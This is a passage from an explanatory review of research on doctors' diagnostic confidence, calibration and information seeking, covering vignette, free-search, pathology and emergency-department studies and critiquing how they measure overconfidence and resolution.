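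The more confident internists were, the fewer further tests they requested. They requested more reference material for harder cases but, according to Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval*, not more second opinions or referrals. Singh told CRICO that "when physicians most needed help, they actually didn't seek it out". That slightly overstates the result, since they did request more reference material.

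Doctors who were more confident requested fewer tests, as expected if they stop testing once they feel sure enough. But Meyer's team did not vary confidence experimentally, so the link could have another cause. An internist who recognises a disease, for example, will feel surer and also see less use in another test. The average confidence of 6.4 on the difficult cases is more worrying. Doctors who stop when they feel fairly sure would stop at about the same point on easy and difficult cases, although they were nearly always wrong on the difficult ones.

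Each internist diagnosed only four cases, too few for the experiment to establish whether individuals knew which of their own diagnoses were doubtful. The harder cases provide especially little evidence, because only about 14 of some 236 answers (5.8%) were correct, leaving few to compare with the wrong ones.

*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* found a similar pattern in a recent experiment. Participants tended to be more confident about the cases they got right more often, with a correlation of about 0.66 across the seven cases. But accuracy ranged from 35% to 70%, while mean confidence ranged only from 6.1 to 7.2 out of 10.

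### Knowing when to ask for help

Charles Friedman of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues had earlier asked a question closer to the decision to gather information. Their 2005 paper covers 216 people at three academic medical centres: 72 senior medical students, 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 faculty internists. Each read two-to-four-page summaries of nine difficult cases from a set of 36. The summaries often left out the biopsy or scan that would have settled the diagnosis.

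Participants listed their diagnoses and then rated, from 1 to 4, whether they would ask for further help. The researchers used this rating as their measure of confidence, so the experiment can't show that confidence affects whether people seek more information. It can show whether people would ask for help on the cases where they needed it.

Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct* (2005) gives the results by level of training. Friedman's team called a case "aligned" if the participant was sure and right, or unsure and wrong. The last column below shows the share of wrong diagnoses, which is also the score that someone with no insight would get by asking for help every time.

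| Group | Diagnoses right | Cases aligned | Aligned by always asking for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | about 26% | 78% | about 74% |
| Residents | 44% | 63% | 56% |
| Faculty internists | 50% | 64% | 50% |

The students' 26% is calculated from the overall figure of 40% and the equal group sizes. Students seem to be the best judges of their own diagnoses, which Friedman explains by saying that the cases were too hard for them and they knew it. The order reverses when each group is compared with always asking for help, which students beat by about 4 points, residents by 7 and faculty by 14. An earlier analysis by Friedman's team found small correlations between confidence and correctness, again highest for students (0.12), followed by faculty (0.10) and residents (0.04).

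Today's Hospitalist also breaks down the misaligned cases, so we can work out how well a rule of getting help when unsure would have done. Faculty were sure of about 54% of their correct diagnoses and 25% of their wrong ones. Under the rule, they would have sought help in about 60% of cases and caught about 75% of their errors, whereas seeking help in 60% of cases at random would have caught 60%. Residents would have sought help in 63% of cases and caught about 73% of their errors. Both groups' sense of when they needed help was therefore only modestly better than chance.

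Unlike Meyer's internists, these doctors were underconfident more often than overconfident. Faculty were unsure of a correct diagnosis in about 23% of cases and sure of a wrong one in about 13%. Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured confidence. A doctor who is 70% sure may well want help, and the researchers would then count that doctor as thinking the diagnosis was wrong.

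Friedman thought patients could be harmed both when doctors are sure but wrong and when they are right but unsure, since unneeded advice may lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis. He worried more about doctors who are sure but wrong, because they don't look for more information and may resist it when it's offered. He concluded that diagnostic support software shouldn't always wait for the doctor to ask.

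### Two answers from one experiment

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether faster diagnoses are less accurate. In the study, 117 internal medicine residents in the Netherlands and the United States first judged six cases that came with a diagnosis, then diagnosed eight new ones. Four of the new cases resembled an earlier case but had a different cause. The researchers expected some residents to repeat the earlier diagnosis, but too few did so for the planned analysis. Correct diagnoses took less time than wrong ones (115 versus 129 seconds).

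After the last case, the residents saw each history again, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and said whether they had wanted additional resources. Staal and colleagues found that each resident's average confidence accounted for 3% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.03), and concluded that most residents were poorly calibrated. But the residents were about 12 points more confident in their correct diagnoses than in their wrong ones, a large difference by the usual standards (0.89 standard deviations).

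The two results are compatible because the R² compares residents with one another, while the 12 points measure each resident's own resolution. A resident deciding whether to look something up needs resolution, and whether a colleague is generally more confident makes no difference to the patient.

R² across residents is also likely to be low when each person sees only eight cases. A resident with a 50% chance of getting each case right would score between two and six more than 90% of the time. If the residents' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, luck would account for about three-quarters of the variance in their scores, and R² would be only about 0.25 even if their confidence matched their true accuracy perfectly. The 0.03 is still low, but it is weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it looks.

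Residents wanted extra resources in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to support Staal and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy did not influence requests. It is compatible with the odds of wanting help being anywhere from over 40% lower to 16% higher after a correct diagnosis. They also compared requests with accuracy and not with confidence, so the experiment does not show whether the unsure residents were the ones who wanted help.

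Some errors may be harder to notice than others. In the four cases where the earlier diagnosis seemed to influence residents, their average confidence was 63% for correct diagnoses, 54% for errors that repeated the earlier diagnosis and 47% for other errors. Only 28 residents wrongly repeated the earlier diagnosis, and the differences were not significant by the researchers' test. If the pattern is real, a feeling of rightness could explain it, because the earlier diagnosis was fresh in the residents' minds.

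### Overconfident, with some insight

Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, designed an experiment to separate overconfidence from resolution. They recruited 52 French general practitioners, emergency physicians and neurologists, and gave each one 60 short cases of sudden headache over five sessions, far more cases than in most such studies. The physicians decided whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours, then marked their confidence on a line from "at random" (50%) to "sure" (100%). Half the cases contained at least one warning sign, such as fever or an abrupt onset, that made them urgent under official guidelines.

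The physicians were right 78.6% of the time but their confidence averaged 87.5%, a gap of 8.9 points, and 46 of the 52 were overconfident. A physician's accuracy did not correlate with their average confidence. As in the experiment with residents, the lack of correlation may partly reflect luck. Even with 60 cases, chance alone would spread the scores by about 5 points, and the middle half of the physicians scored between 75% and 83%.

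Lakhlifi and colleagues also found that better performers were less overconfident, with a correlation of −0.69. This adds little because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a physician who scores higher will look less overconfident even if confidence has nothing to do with accuracy. If the two were unrelated, one would expect a correlation of about −0.69, given how widely the physicians' scores and ratings varied.

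The physicians were somewhat more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, by 4 percentage points for the typical physician. Their confidence averaged 89.0% when they correctly called a case urgent and 87.7% when they correctly called one non-urgent. It averaged 84.2% when they missed an urgent case and 81.7% when they raised a false alarm.

The researchers also calculated metacognitive efficiency, the ratio meta-d′/d′. Here d′ measures how well a physician tells urgent cases from non-urgent ones, and meta-d′ is the d′ one would infer from how well the physician's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means that confidence makes full use of the evidence behind the decision, and 0 means that it carries no information about whether the decision was right. The physicians' ratio was 0.60, which is typical of people judging simple images in the laboratory.

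Doctors' insight can therefore be respectable by one standard but of little practical use. A gap of 4 points, with average confidence above 80% even for wrong answers, gives a doctor little to act on, and Lakhlifi and colleagues question whether it would change behaviour. The missed cases are the most troubling, because a physician who is 84% sure that a headache is not urgent is implying a 16% chance that it is, which may well be above the threshold for testing for a condition such as a brain bleed.

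Much as in Meyer's study, the physicians were also no less sure of the cases they found hardest. Median accuracy was 86.5% on cases with no warning sign, 87.5% on those with two or more, and only 57.7% on those with one, but confidence did not vary with the number of warning signs.

Other studies have found bigger differences in confidence between right and wrong answers. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, average confidence was 72 for correct diagnoses and 57 for incorrect ones. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* found that clinicians were overconfident about statistics questions but more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones.

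At the end, the physicians in the French experiment also guessed how many of the 60 cases they had got right. Lakhlifi and colleagues report that these guesses were about 10 points too low on average, so the same people were overconfident on individual cases but underconfident overall. The paper also gives a median guess of 83.3%, which would be too high, so the result needs checking. If it holds, it would fit with *Self-monitoring and its relationship to medical knowledge*, which cites research showing that people can judge individual answers as they go but not their overall ability.

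### Experience, knowledge and difficulty

Aiyer and colleagues bring many of these experiments together in a scoping review of 77 studies, published in December 2025. Of these, 33 tested how well confidence matched accuracy, and they found limited evidence that it did. Some reported overconfidence and others underconfidence.

Experience did not reliably improve calibration. Some studies found no improvement, although experienced clinicians seemed better at recognising a complex case and lowering their confidence. They were also less likely to read neutral findings as support for a diagnosis they already favoured. In one study of medical students, calibration improved with years of education but not with knowledge, which researchers measure with standardised tests. In another study, residents' knowledge had no direct link to calibration.

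Aiyer and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information gathered, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information. If so, confidence could grow over a career without a matching gain in accuracy. But the suggestion rests on only a few studies, and the evidence on experience is mixed. Kämmer, Hautz and März (2020), in *Self-monitoring accuracy does not increase throughout undergraduate medical education*, found that students did not become better at judging their own accuracy during medical school. The researchers who did find improvement with seniority thought that students judge themselves better on cases they can handle, and that senior students can handle more cases.

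Studies that compare students with qualified doctors tend to find that the doctors' confidence follows their accuracy more closely. Nederhand, Tabbers and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Performance Standards and Medical Experience on Diagnostic Calibration Accuracy*, found that specialists were better calibrated than students. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, used photographs of skin conditions instead of written cases. Medical students, dermatology residents and certified dermatologists, fewer than 70 people in all, viewed 50 images. For each image, they chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence and decided whether to do nothing, order tests, consult someone or treat.

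| Measure | Students | Residents | Certified dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, in points | 14.8 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Resolution, as a correlation | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Correlation between confidence and the choice to act or do nothing | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

The correlations are gammas, which run from −1 to 1. A gamma of 0.35 means that when a dermatologist got one image right and another wrong, and gave them different confidence ratings, the correct one had the higher rating about 68% of the time. For students the figure was about 54%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

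Residents and certified dermatologists did not differ significantly in accuracy, overconfidence or resolution, but they did differ in how closely their next step followed their confidence. Learning to act on doubt may therefore take longer than learning to feel it, although the groups were small. "Acting" here also includes treating the patient, so the last row does not measure information gathering alone. Despite good average scores, participants chose the wrong diagnosis and recommended doing nothing in 12% of answers on the ten melanomas, a potentially fatal skin cancer.

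There is less evidence that additional years of experience help qualified doctors. Lakhlifi and colleagues found no effect of seniority, though with 52 physicians they could have missed a modest one. CRICO reports that in Meyer's experiment, the internists' age was unrelated to their accuracy, confidence or the tests they ordered.

Case difficulty has a clearer effect. Aiyer and colleagues describe studies in which researchers made cases harder by adding other illnesses or conflicting findings. When confidence stays constant and accuracy drops, overconfidence rises. This is the hard–easy effect, people's tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists have also found outside medicine.

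The review is a good overview of the field but a weak basis for estimating how large these effects are. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the 77 studies, 42 of which had fewer than 100 participants. They also counted all the common measures as "calibration", including correlation across people, so a study like that of Staal and colleagues could support either conclusion, depending on which result a reviewer recorded.

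### What the written cases leave out

A strength of vignettes is that researchers know the correct diagnosis, but the way they choose cases can make doctors look overconfident when they aren't. The man with chest pain described earlier had a 70% chance of a heart attack after his first troponin result. If 100 men had identical findings and 70 of them were having a heart attack, a doctor who diagnosed a heart attack in all 100 with 70% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. But a researcher looking for a difficult case would choose one of the other 30, and on that case the same doctor would be wrong and look 70 points overconfident.

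The French experiment provides some evidence of this. Half its cases were urgent, but Lakhlifi and colleagues did not tell the participants that. General practitioners missed an average of 10.6 of the 30 urgent cases and neurologists missed 4.3, but neurologists had fewer correct answers on the non-urgent cases. The researchers suggest that neurologists see more headaches that need urgent investigation. If so, each group may have been answering as it would for its own patients.

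Because almost every doctor got Meyer's harder cases wrong, average confidence on them could have been at most 5.8 points too low but as much as 94 points too high. A doctor who gave a middling rating out of caution would have counted as badly overconfident. A rating of 6.4 was still too high, since a doctor with good resolution should have noticed that something didn't fit. But the 58-point gap is not an estimate of how overconfident internists are with their own patients.

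The decisions in these experiments had no real consequences, and it is hard to say which way that biases the results. Requesting a test had no drawback for participants, which may explain why the residents in Staal and colleagues' study wanted extra resources in 63% of cases. But a wrong diagnosis would harm no one, so they also had less reason to check. Rating their confidence may also change how people think, as Lakhlifi and colleagues point out, and doctors don't normally do this after each decision.

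The most serious limitation for understanding when doctors look for more information is that the researchers chose what the participants saw. Aiyer and colleagues cite an experiment in which clinicians were more confident when they received all the information than when they had to gather it, and another in which extra information raised confidence even though it had no diagnostic value. A complete case summary may therefore make doctors more confident than they would be on the ward, and it may also make them more accurate. A doctor who settles on a diagnosis too early may never ask the question that would have contradicted it, but a vignette supplies the answer anyway, unlike an experiment in which doctors must choose their own questions.

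## Experiments in which doctors choose how much to ask

Free-search experiments start with a short description of a patient and let the doctor decide what to find out next. Such experiments are rare. Aiyer and colleagues found that only ten of 77 studies varied the information clinicians received or let them look for it, and they call the evidence on whether confidence affects the search mixed. Kourtidis and colleagues published the most direct test in 2022, a set of three online experiments with family doctors in England. In all three, doctors who started out surer of their diagnosis were less likely to change it. In the two that let doctors request information, the surer doctors also requested less.

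### Up to seven questions about a patient

Kourtidis and colleagues wanted to explain why, in three earlier studies by members of the same research group, family doctors made more accurate diagnoses when they saw a list of possible conditions at the start of the consultation. They suspected that the list weakened the feeling of rightness that comes with a first idea, so that doctors asked more questions, weighed the answers more fairly and changed their minds more readily.

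In the main test, 248 doctors, about nine in ten of them fully qualified, each worked through a case of chest pain and a case of constipation. The opening description of the chest pain suggested either a strained chest wall or angina, a heart problem, and that of the constipation suggested either irritable bowel syndrome or bowel cancer. Doctors typed in a diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. They could then request up to seven pieces of information, one at a time, from a menu that included family history, previous episodes and pain intensity. After each one, they rated how strongly it supported their diagnosis, then chose to continue or stop. On their second case, they also saw a list of 12 possible diagnoses before requesting anything.

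Doctors requested 4.26 cues on average. Each extra point of initial certainty was associated with about 8% fewer requests (rate ratio 0.918, 95% interval 0.90 to 0.94). At that rate, a doctor who was five points more certain than a similar doctor would be expected to request about a third fewer cues (0.918⁵ ≈ 0.65).

The table shows what the estimates imply for the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Average | One point surer | Five points surer |
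|---|---|---|---|
| Cues requested (up to 7) | 4.26 | 8% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Rated support from each cue (0–10) | 6.11 | 0.5 points higher | 2.6 points higher |
| Changing the initial diagnosis | 17% of cases | odds 32% lower | odds 85% lower |
| Alternative diagnoses listed at the end | 1.28 | 5% fewer | 22% fewer |

The five-point column compares quite different doctors, since average certainty was only moderate. But the seven-cue limit may have hidden part of the link between certainty and information gathering, because a doctor who would have asked ten questions was counted as asking seven.

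### Whether certainty was the cause

Kourtidis and colleagues call initial certainty the main driver of doctors' behaviour. Their results are consistent with that, but they measured certainty rather than assigning it. As with Meyer's internists, recognising the disease could explain both the certainty and the shorter search. The analysis adjusted for the seriousness of the initial diagnosis and the doctor's open-mindedness, as measured by a questionnaire, but apparently not for which case the doctor was reading. If one case looked clearer than the other, that alone would link certainty with shorter searches.

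The link could also reflect doctors' habits. In a follow-up experiment, each doctor saw only one case, so the analysis compared different doctors. The rate ratios were almost the same (0.906 and 0.915). Some doctors may be both confident and brisk, in which case making them less confident might not lead them to ask more. The colour experiments in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* dealt with this problem by changing people's confidence while holding their accuracy constant. The experiments with family doctors had no successful equivalent.

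The list of diagnoses was meant to lower doctors' certainty but did not do so reliably. In an experiment with 194 doctors, the researchers showed a list of 18 or 23 possible diagnoses for at least ten seconds, then gave further findings that fitted the doctor's diagnosis but could also suggest others. Certainty fell by 0.99 points with the list and 0.72 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors ordered about three tests either way. Some complained that the list was long, distracting or confusing.

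Kourtidis and colleagues cut the list to 12 diagnoses for the experiment with seven cues, but doctors requested only slightly more cues with the list than without it (4.37 versus 4.16). Their certainty changed by about the same amount either way. Contrary to what the researchers expected, doctors rated the cues as slightly more supportive of their own diagnosis when they had seen the list. The researchers suspected that doctors were finding their own diagnosis on the list and taking this as confirmation.

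To check whether seeing a diagnosis on a list made doctors less likely to change it, the researchers recruited a new group and removed the expected diagnosis from the list. Among the 190 doctors who still gave that diagnosis, the odds of later changing it were about twice as high as among doctors who had seen it on the list. But they were no more likely to change it than doctors who had seen no list at all. The effect is plausible and would matter for AI-generated suggestions too, but the evidence is thin because the researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of randomising doctors between them, and most of the other comparisons showed no clear difference.

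Certainty may still affect how much information doctors gather. If the list did not lower certainty, the experiment could not show what happens when certainty falls. Doctors also re-rated their initial diagnosis only after they had finished asking questions, so the experiment would have missed a brief loss of certainty. The estimate of the list's effect on requests was also imprecise, compatible with anything from 3% fewer requests to 15% more.

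Kourtidis and colleagues point out that doctors who have just stated their certainty may be reluctant to revise it, so asking for a rating may have reduced any benefit from the list. The earlier studies, in which lists improved accuracy without significantly increasing the number of tests, did not ask for a rating. They also allowed far more questions, and doctors asked 19 on average in the written cases. Members of the group later examined doctors' notes from consultations with actors. Doctors without a list had mostly recorded findings related to their final diagnosis, while those with a list had also recorded others. The HyGene model would predict this, since a newly suggested diagnosis makes different questions worth asking. A list may therefore change what doctors ask about more than how much they ask.

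### Whether asking less was a mistake

Kourtidis and colleagues designed the seven cues to have almost no diagnostic value. Doctors who asked learned, for example, that the patient had no family history of illness, a normal resting ECG or no blood in the stool. Under the threshold model, a cue that cannot change the decision is not worth requesting. The sure doctors who stopped after one or two cues therefore lost very little compared with those who requested all seven.

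The doctors did not know in advance that every answer would be uninformative. A question's value depends on all its possible answers, so asking about blood in the stool is sensible when a patient may have bowel cancer, even if the answer turns out to be no. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a doctor who stopped because the remaining questions were unlikely to help from one who stopped out of carelessness. The cases also had no correct diagnosis to check against. About 79% of responses gave the diagnosis that the opening description was meant to suggest, but this does not show whether the more confident doctors were right more or less often.

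The support ratings are better evidence of a bias. A cue's likelihood ratio is the same however sure the doctor already is, so two doctors with the same diagnosis should rate the same cue as equally supportive. Yet the surer one tended to rate it higher. Another possible explanation is that people who choose high numbers on one scale also choose them on another. The average rating of 6.11 is also hard to interpret. The scale ran from "no support" to "strong support", so a neutral cue should score 0, but many doctors probably used the middle to mean that a cue was compatible with their diagnosis.

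Doctors also rated the cues as much more supportive of benign diagnoses than of serious ones. Without the list, the average rating was 7.29 for irritable bowel syndrome and 3.16 for bowel cancer. Kourtidis and colleagues describe the reading of cues for benign diagnoses as more biased, but part of the difference may be good judgement, since a lack of blood in the stool makes cancer somewhat less likely.

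### A case in which the questions mattered

Asking less had a drawback in an earlier experiment. Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney (2009), in *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, gave 84 family doctors the case of a 60-year-old former smoker who had had chest pain on and off for a week. The pain began while he was lifting a washing machine, and he thought he had pulled a muscle. The doctors could ask anything, and a researcher displayed the answers on a screen.

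Doctors who asked the right questions learned that the patient's pain came on in the garden, eased with rest and was getting worse, that it had spread to his right arm the day before, and that his father had had a heart attack at 65. They could also learn that his chest was tender to the touch, which suggests a muscular cause, and that his resting ECG was normal. The evidence was fairly balanced, but a heart problem could kill him, so the researchers judged that a doctor should arrange further investigation even if a pulled muscle seemed more likely.

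Forty-five of the doctors diagnosed only a muscular problem and sent the patient home with anti-inflammatory drugs, and 33 of them arranged no follow-up. The other 39 either named a heart problem as a possibility or managed him as if he might have one. These doctors asked about 20 cues on average, compared with 16 in the first group, and took 9 minutes rather than 6.5. The two groups also asked about different things.

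| Cue requested | Heart problem considered | Muscular problem only |
|---|---|---|
| Resting ECG | 82% | 37% |
| Whether rest relieves the pain | 74% | 38% |
| Family history of heart disease | 62% | 31% |
| Tenderness when pressing on the chest | 64% | 89% |

Doctors who asked for the ECG were more likely to diagnose a heart problem, even though the result was normal and so counted slightly against one. They probably asked because they were already worried about the heart, or because they were more thorough in general. In their own review of the evidence, the researchers counted a normal ECG as evidence against a heart problem, which is another reason to doubt that the cues in the experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues were entirely neutral.

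Some doctors in the muscular group would have got the diagnosis wrong even if they had asked more questions. The researchers went back over the case with 52 of the doctors and asked how they had interpreted each answer. The muscular group interpreted 40% of the important cues correctly, compared with 76% in the other group. Most did not think of gardening as exertion, and some said that rest had relieved the pain by giving a sore muscle a break. One found the pain in the right arm reassuring because "it's not his left arm", although pain spreading to the right arm is a recognised sign of a heart attack. The doctors gave these explanations after making their decisions, so some may be justifications they thought of later.

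This experiment provides weak evidence on confidence. At the end of the interview, doctors rated their certainty in their leading diagnosis from 0 to 100. The muscular group averaged 71 and the other group 61. Within the muscular group, doctors who never mentioned a follow-up averaged 78 and those who arranged one averaged 65. Both differences are in the direction expected if surer doctors search less, but neither was statistically significant.

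Across the seven cases in the larger study from which this one came, only the number of critical cues doctors asked for predicted their accuracy, and years of experience did not. Critical cues were those that could help separate the competing diagnoses.

In *Avoiding premature closure and reaching diagnostic accuracy*, Krupat, Wormwood and colleagues (2017) also found that participants who asked for more information were more accurate, but seniority was not linked to accuracy. They gave four complex cases to 25 third-year medical students, 25 residents and 25 faculty internists. The first four rounds of information in each case pointed towards a narrowing set of diagnoses, and information from the fifth round onwards conflicted with those diagnoses. Anyone who stopped before the fifth round therefore missed the conflicting evidence. Accuracy was also higher among participants who listed more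 possible diagnoses and those who were more willing to switch diagnoses. Krupat and colleagues recorded certainty too, but do not list it among the factors linked to accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence about premature closure than about confidence as its cause.

### Asking about one disease at a time

Doctors can also ask plenty of questions and learn little from the answers. Suppose that two diseases, A and B, are equally likely, the patient has a fever and a rash, and 80% of people with A have a fever. The doctor next needs to find out how common fever is in B. Judging by the fever alone, the chance of A stays at 50% if 80% of people with B have a fever too, but rises to 80% if only 20% of them do.

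Many people would prefer to find out how common the rash is in A. Even if the answer is 90%, which sounds like strong support for A, the doctor still cannot tell A from B, because the rash may be just as common in B. Psychologists call this preference for information about a single hypothesis pseudodiagnosticity.

In 1982, Kern and Doherty asked 65 senior medical students to choose symptom information that would help them decide which of two diagnoses better fitted hypothetical patients. Of the students, 83% did not choose the information they needed to compare the diagnoses. They overwhelmingly looked for facts about one disease and ignored the equally plausible alternative.

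Pseudodiagnosticity, the tendency to collect facts about one disease without comparing it with the alternatives, is a problem for any study that only counts requests. A student who collects four facts about disease A has asked for more than one who collects a single fact about each disease, but may know less about which disease the patient has. The longer search could also make the student more confident, if they treat each finding that is common in disease A as support for it. A low-confidence doctor who asks more questions is therefore not necessarily searching well.

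The 83% probably overstates the problem on the ward, because an experienced doctor already has some idea of how common a fever is in each disease and mostly needs to find out whether the patient has one. *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012) reports an experiment in which the relevance of the first feature people saw determined whether they then chose useful or pseudodiagnostic information. It also cites research suggesting that people search better when choosing between courses of action than when working out which hypothesis is true, though doctors usually have to do both.

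### When more information only adds confidence

If people search until they feel sure enough, their confidence needs to rise because the information is good, not just because there is more of it. The classic evidence that it can rise for the wrong reason is an experiment that the psychologist Stuart Oskamp published in 1965. The 32 judges were eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates. None took part as physicians, and they did not choose how much to read. Oskamp gave them a young man's life history in four instalments. After each, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about his behaviour and attitudes and rated their confidence.

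Average accuracy rose from 26% after the first instalment to 28% after the last, while average confidence rose from 33% to 53%, so overconfidence grew from about 7 percentage points to 25. Guessing would have scored 20%. Someone who planned to read until they were 50% sure would have reached that level by the last instalment with almost no gain in accuracy.

This is an extreme case, because the file may not have contained the answers. Medical tests often improve accuracy, as the second troponin sample does for the man with chest pain. But the experiment with seven cues showed a milder version of the same pattern. After reading cues with little diagnostic value, family doctors who had started with a benign diagnosis became 1.24 points more confident in it. Some of that increase was probably reasonable, since the answers were reassuring. Doctors who had started with a serious diagnosis became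 0.41 points less confident.

*Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026) applies Oskamp's method to medical diagnosis, though its participants were 86 US undergraduates rather than clinicians. The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. One received no medical information, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes, and the third kept the sheet throughout. All the students then saw each hypothetical patient's symptoms in three stages. At each stage they chose one of four diagnoses and rated their confidence.

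Overall, overconfidence rose from 15 points after the first instalment to 21 after the last, but this rise could have been due to chance, so the experiment only weakly supports Oskamp's result. The groups differed more clearly. By the last instalment, students who had studied the sheet for five minutes were overconfident by 37 points, compared with 23 for those who had never seen it and 3 for those who still had it.

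The same students then worked through new cases in which they could decline further symptoms. The five-minute group asked for less, but all three groups were equally accurate on these cases. In both experiments, accuracy did not improve noticeably from one instalment to the next. As with the family doctors and their neutral cues, those who asked for less seem to have lost little accuracy.

It is also unclear whether overconfidence reduced their requests. The researchers assigned different amounts of study, which could affect requests in other ways. For example, students who still had the sheet could look up any new symptom, so they had a better reason to ask for one. The experiment is good evidence that a little study can make people ask less, but weaker evidence that it does so by raising their confidence.

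### Requests that go to the doubtful cases

Searching more is most useful when the diagnosis is wrong. *Are Pathologists Self-Aware of Their Diagnostic Accuracy?* (Clayton, Eguchi and colleagues, 2023) examined whether pathologists ask for more information in those cases. In one study, 187 pathologists each read 48 skin biopsies, and in another, 115 each read 60 breast biopsies, with one slide per case. After each diagnosis, the pathologists rated their confidence from 1 to 6 and said whether they would want a second opinion. Those reading skin biopsies also said whether they would order special stains or other tests. They couldn't actually get the second opinions or tests. The correct diagnosis was the one that three experienced pathologists had agreed on.

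Clayton and colleagues measured resolution with the AUROC. The average was 0.64 for skin and 0.66 for breast, modestly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Individual pathologists ranged from 0.37 to 0.87. For pathologists with poor and good resolution, the table shows how many times higher the odds of a request were when the diagnosis was wrong than when it was correct.

| Request | AUROC of 0.5 | AUROC of 0.8 |
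|---|---|---|
| Second opinion, skin | 1.18 | 4.59 |
| Special stains or tests, skin | 1.08 | 2.47 |
| Second opinion, breast | 1.57 | 4.11 |

To see what the odds mean, suppose that two pathologists each want an unnecessary second opinion on 20% of the skin biopsies they get right. The one with an AUROC of 0.8 would want a second opinion on about 53% of the biopsies they get wrong, compared with about 23% for the one with an AUROC of 0.5. A typical pathologist falls between the two.

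This is some of the better evidence that confidence guides requests for help. If pathologists ignored their confidence when deciding whether to ask, there would be no obvious reason for those with better resolution to target their requests better. Accuracy does not explain the difference, because it was essentially unrelated to AUROC in both studies. But the pathologists rated their confidence and made requests on the same form at about the same time, so some may have asked for help because they had just recorded a low rating. They also gave up nothing by asking.

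Aiyer and colleagues summarise this as a finding about better-calibrated pathologists, but the AUROC measures only resolution, so an overconfident pathologist can still score well, as Doctor B did in the earlier example. The result therefore doesn't show that reducing overconfidence would improve requests.

Resolution was also unrelated to years of practice, caseload or specialist training. Clayton and colleagues think one reason may be that pathologists rarely learn whether they were right, or learn only months or years later.

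### Following doctors through real cases

Written cases and slides leave out most of what a doctor does when meeting a patient. *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* reports on doctors in a Zurich emergency department, who were free to choose what information to gather. A psychology student followed 11 residents through 55 cases and noted every question, examination and test. The student and the resident then made a grid showing the information in the order it came up, the diagnoses under consideration, and the resident's confidence in each diagnosis at each step.

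On average, a case involved 7.9 cues and 3.2 suspected diagnoses. The residents thought of 2.3 possible diagnoses after about two cues, then gathered about six more cues to check them. In 45% of cases they added a new possibility while checking, but 87% of final diagnoses were among those they had thought of at the start. The early list therefore mattered a great deal, as HyGene would predict.

Residents' confidence tended to end at the extremes. Many final diagnoses ended at "practically certain", and 54% of rejected diagnoses ended at "practically impossible". These ratings could mean that residents searched until they reached a desired level of confidence, or only that they had good evidence by the end. The researchers acknowledge that they can't say why a resident stopped.

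Two other results suggest that confidence and the amount of search can vary separately. Residents with more months of experience gathered fewer cues while checking their diagnoses (r = −0.35), but they were no more confident. Residents were more confident in the final diagnosis when a case closely resembled one they had seen before, but they did not gather noticeably fewer cues. Experienced residents may ask fewer questions because they know which ones matter, without feeling any surer. The correlations come from only 11 residents, so one or two unusual people could account for much of the pattern.

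The residents also gave all their confidence ratings from memory, usually just after the patient had left. By then they knew the test results, which may have affected how sure they remembered being at the start.

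## Confidence, test orders and surveys in everyday practice

The Zurich residents rated their confidence from memory, usually when they already knew the test results. In *What determines diagnostic resource consumption in emergency medicine*, Hautz, Sauter and colleagues (2020) collected ratings for many more patients at the university hospital in Bern, but the doctors there also gave their ratings late, after the emergency work-up. The researchers asked emergency doctors to fill in a questionnaire each time they admitted a patient to a medical ward. The doctors used 5-point scales to rate their confidence in the diagnosis, the difficulty of the case, their familiarity with similar cases, their tiredness and their workload.

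### How much confidence counted in Bern

The analysis covered 473 patients and 38 doctors. Hautz and colleagues measured diagnostic effort in tax points, the unit that Swiss hospitals use for billing, each worth a little less than a franc. The median was 1,172 points per patient. Across all patients, 44% of the points were for doctors' own work, 30% for laboratory tests and 27% for imaging.

The table shows how many more points a patient used when each factor was one standard deviation higher and the others stayed the same.

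| Factor | Extra tax points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Case felt harder (uncertainty, difficulty and unfamiliarity combined) | 147.5 | 87.3 to 207.7 |
| Patient more acutely ill | 126.0 | 65.5 to 186.6 |
| Patient older or with more long-term illness | 51.0 | −9.4 to 111.4 |
| Doctor less experienced | 27.9 | −32.7 to 88.5 |
| Doctor more tired, or department busier | −3.4 | −63.7 to 57.0 |

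It is uncertain whether doctors' confidence in the case at hand affects diagnostic spending more than how ill the patient is. Hautz and colleagues rank confidence first, but the intervals for the two factors overlap almost completely. Their confidence factor also combines ratings of uncertainty, unfamiliarity and difficulty. Taken alone, a one-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty went with 102 extra points, compared with 127 for unfamiliarity and 176 for difficulty. When the researchers entered every rating as a separate variable, only difficulty, of the three, remained statistically significant.

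A case can be difficult without being uncertain. A patient with heart failure, kidney disease and pneumonia may need a lot of tests even if the doctor is sure of all three diagnoses. But the ratings of difficulty and uncertainty also overlap, so the statistical model may have attributed some of the effect of uncertainty to difficulty. The published intervals imply that uncertainty alone accounted for about 2% of the variation in spending between patients, and all five factors together for less than 10%.

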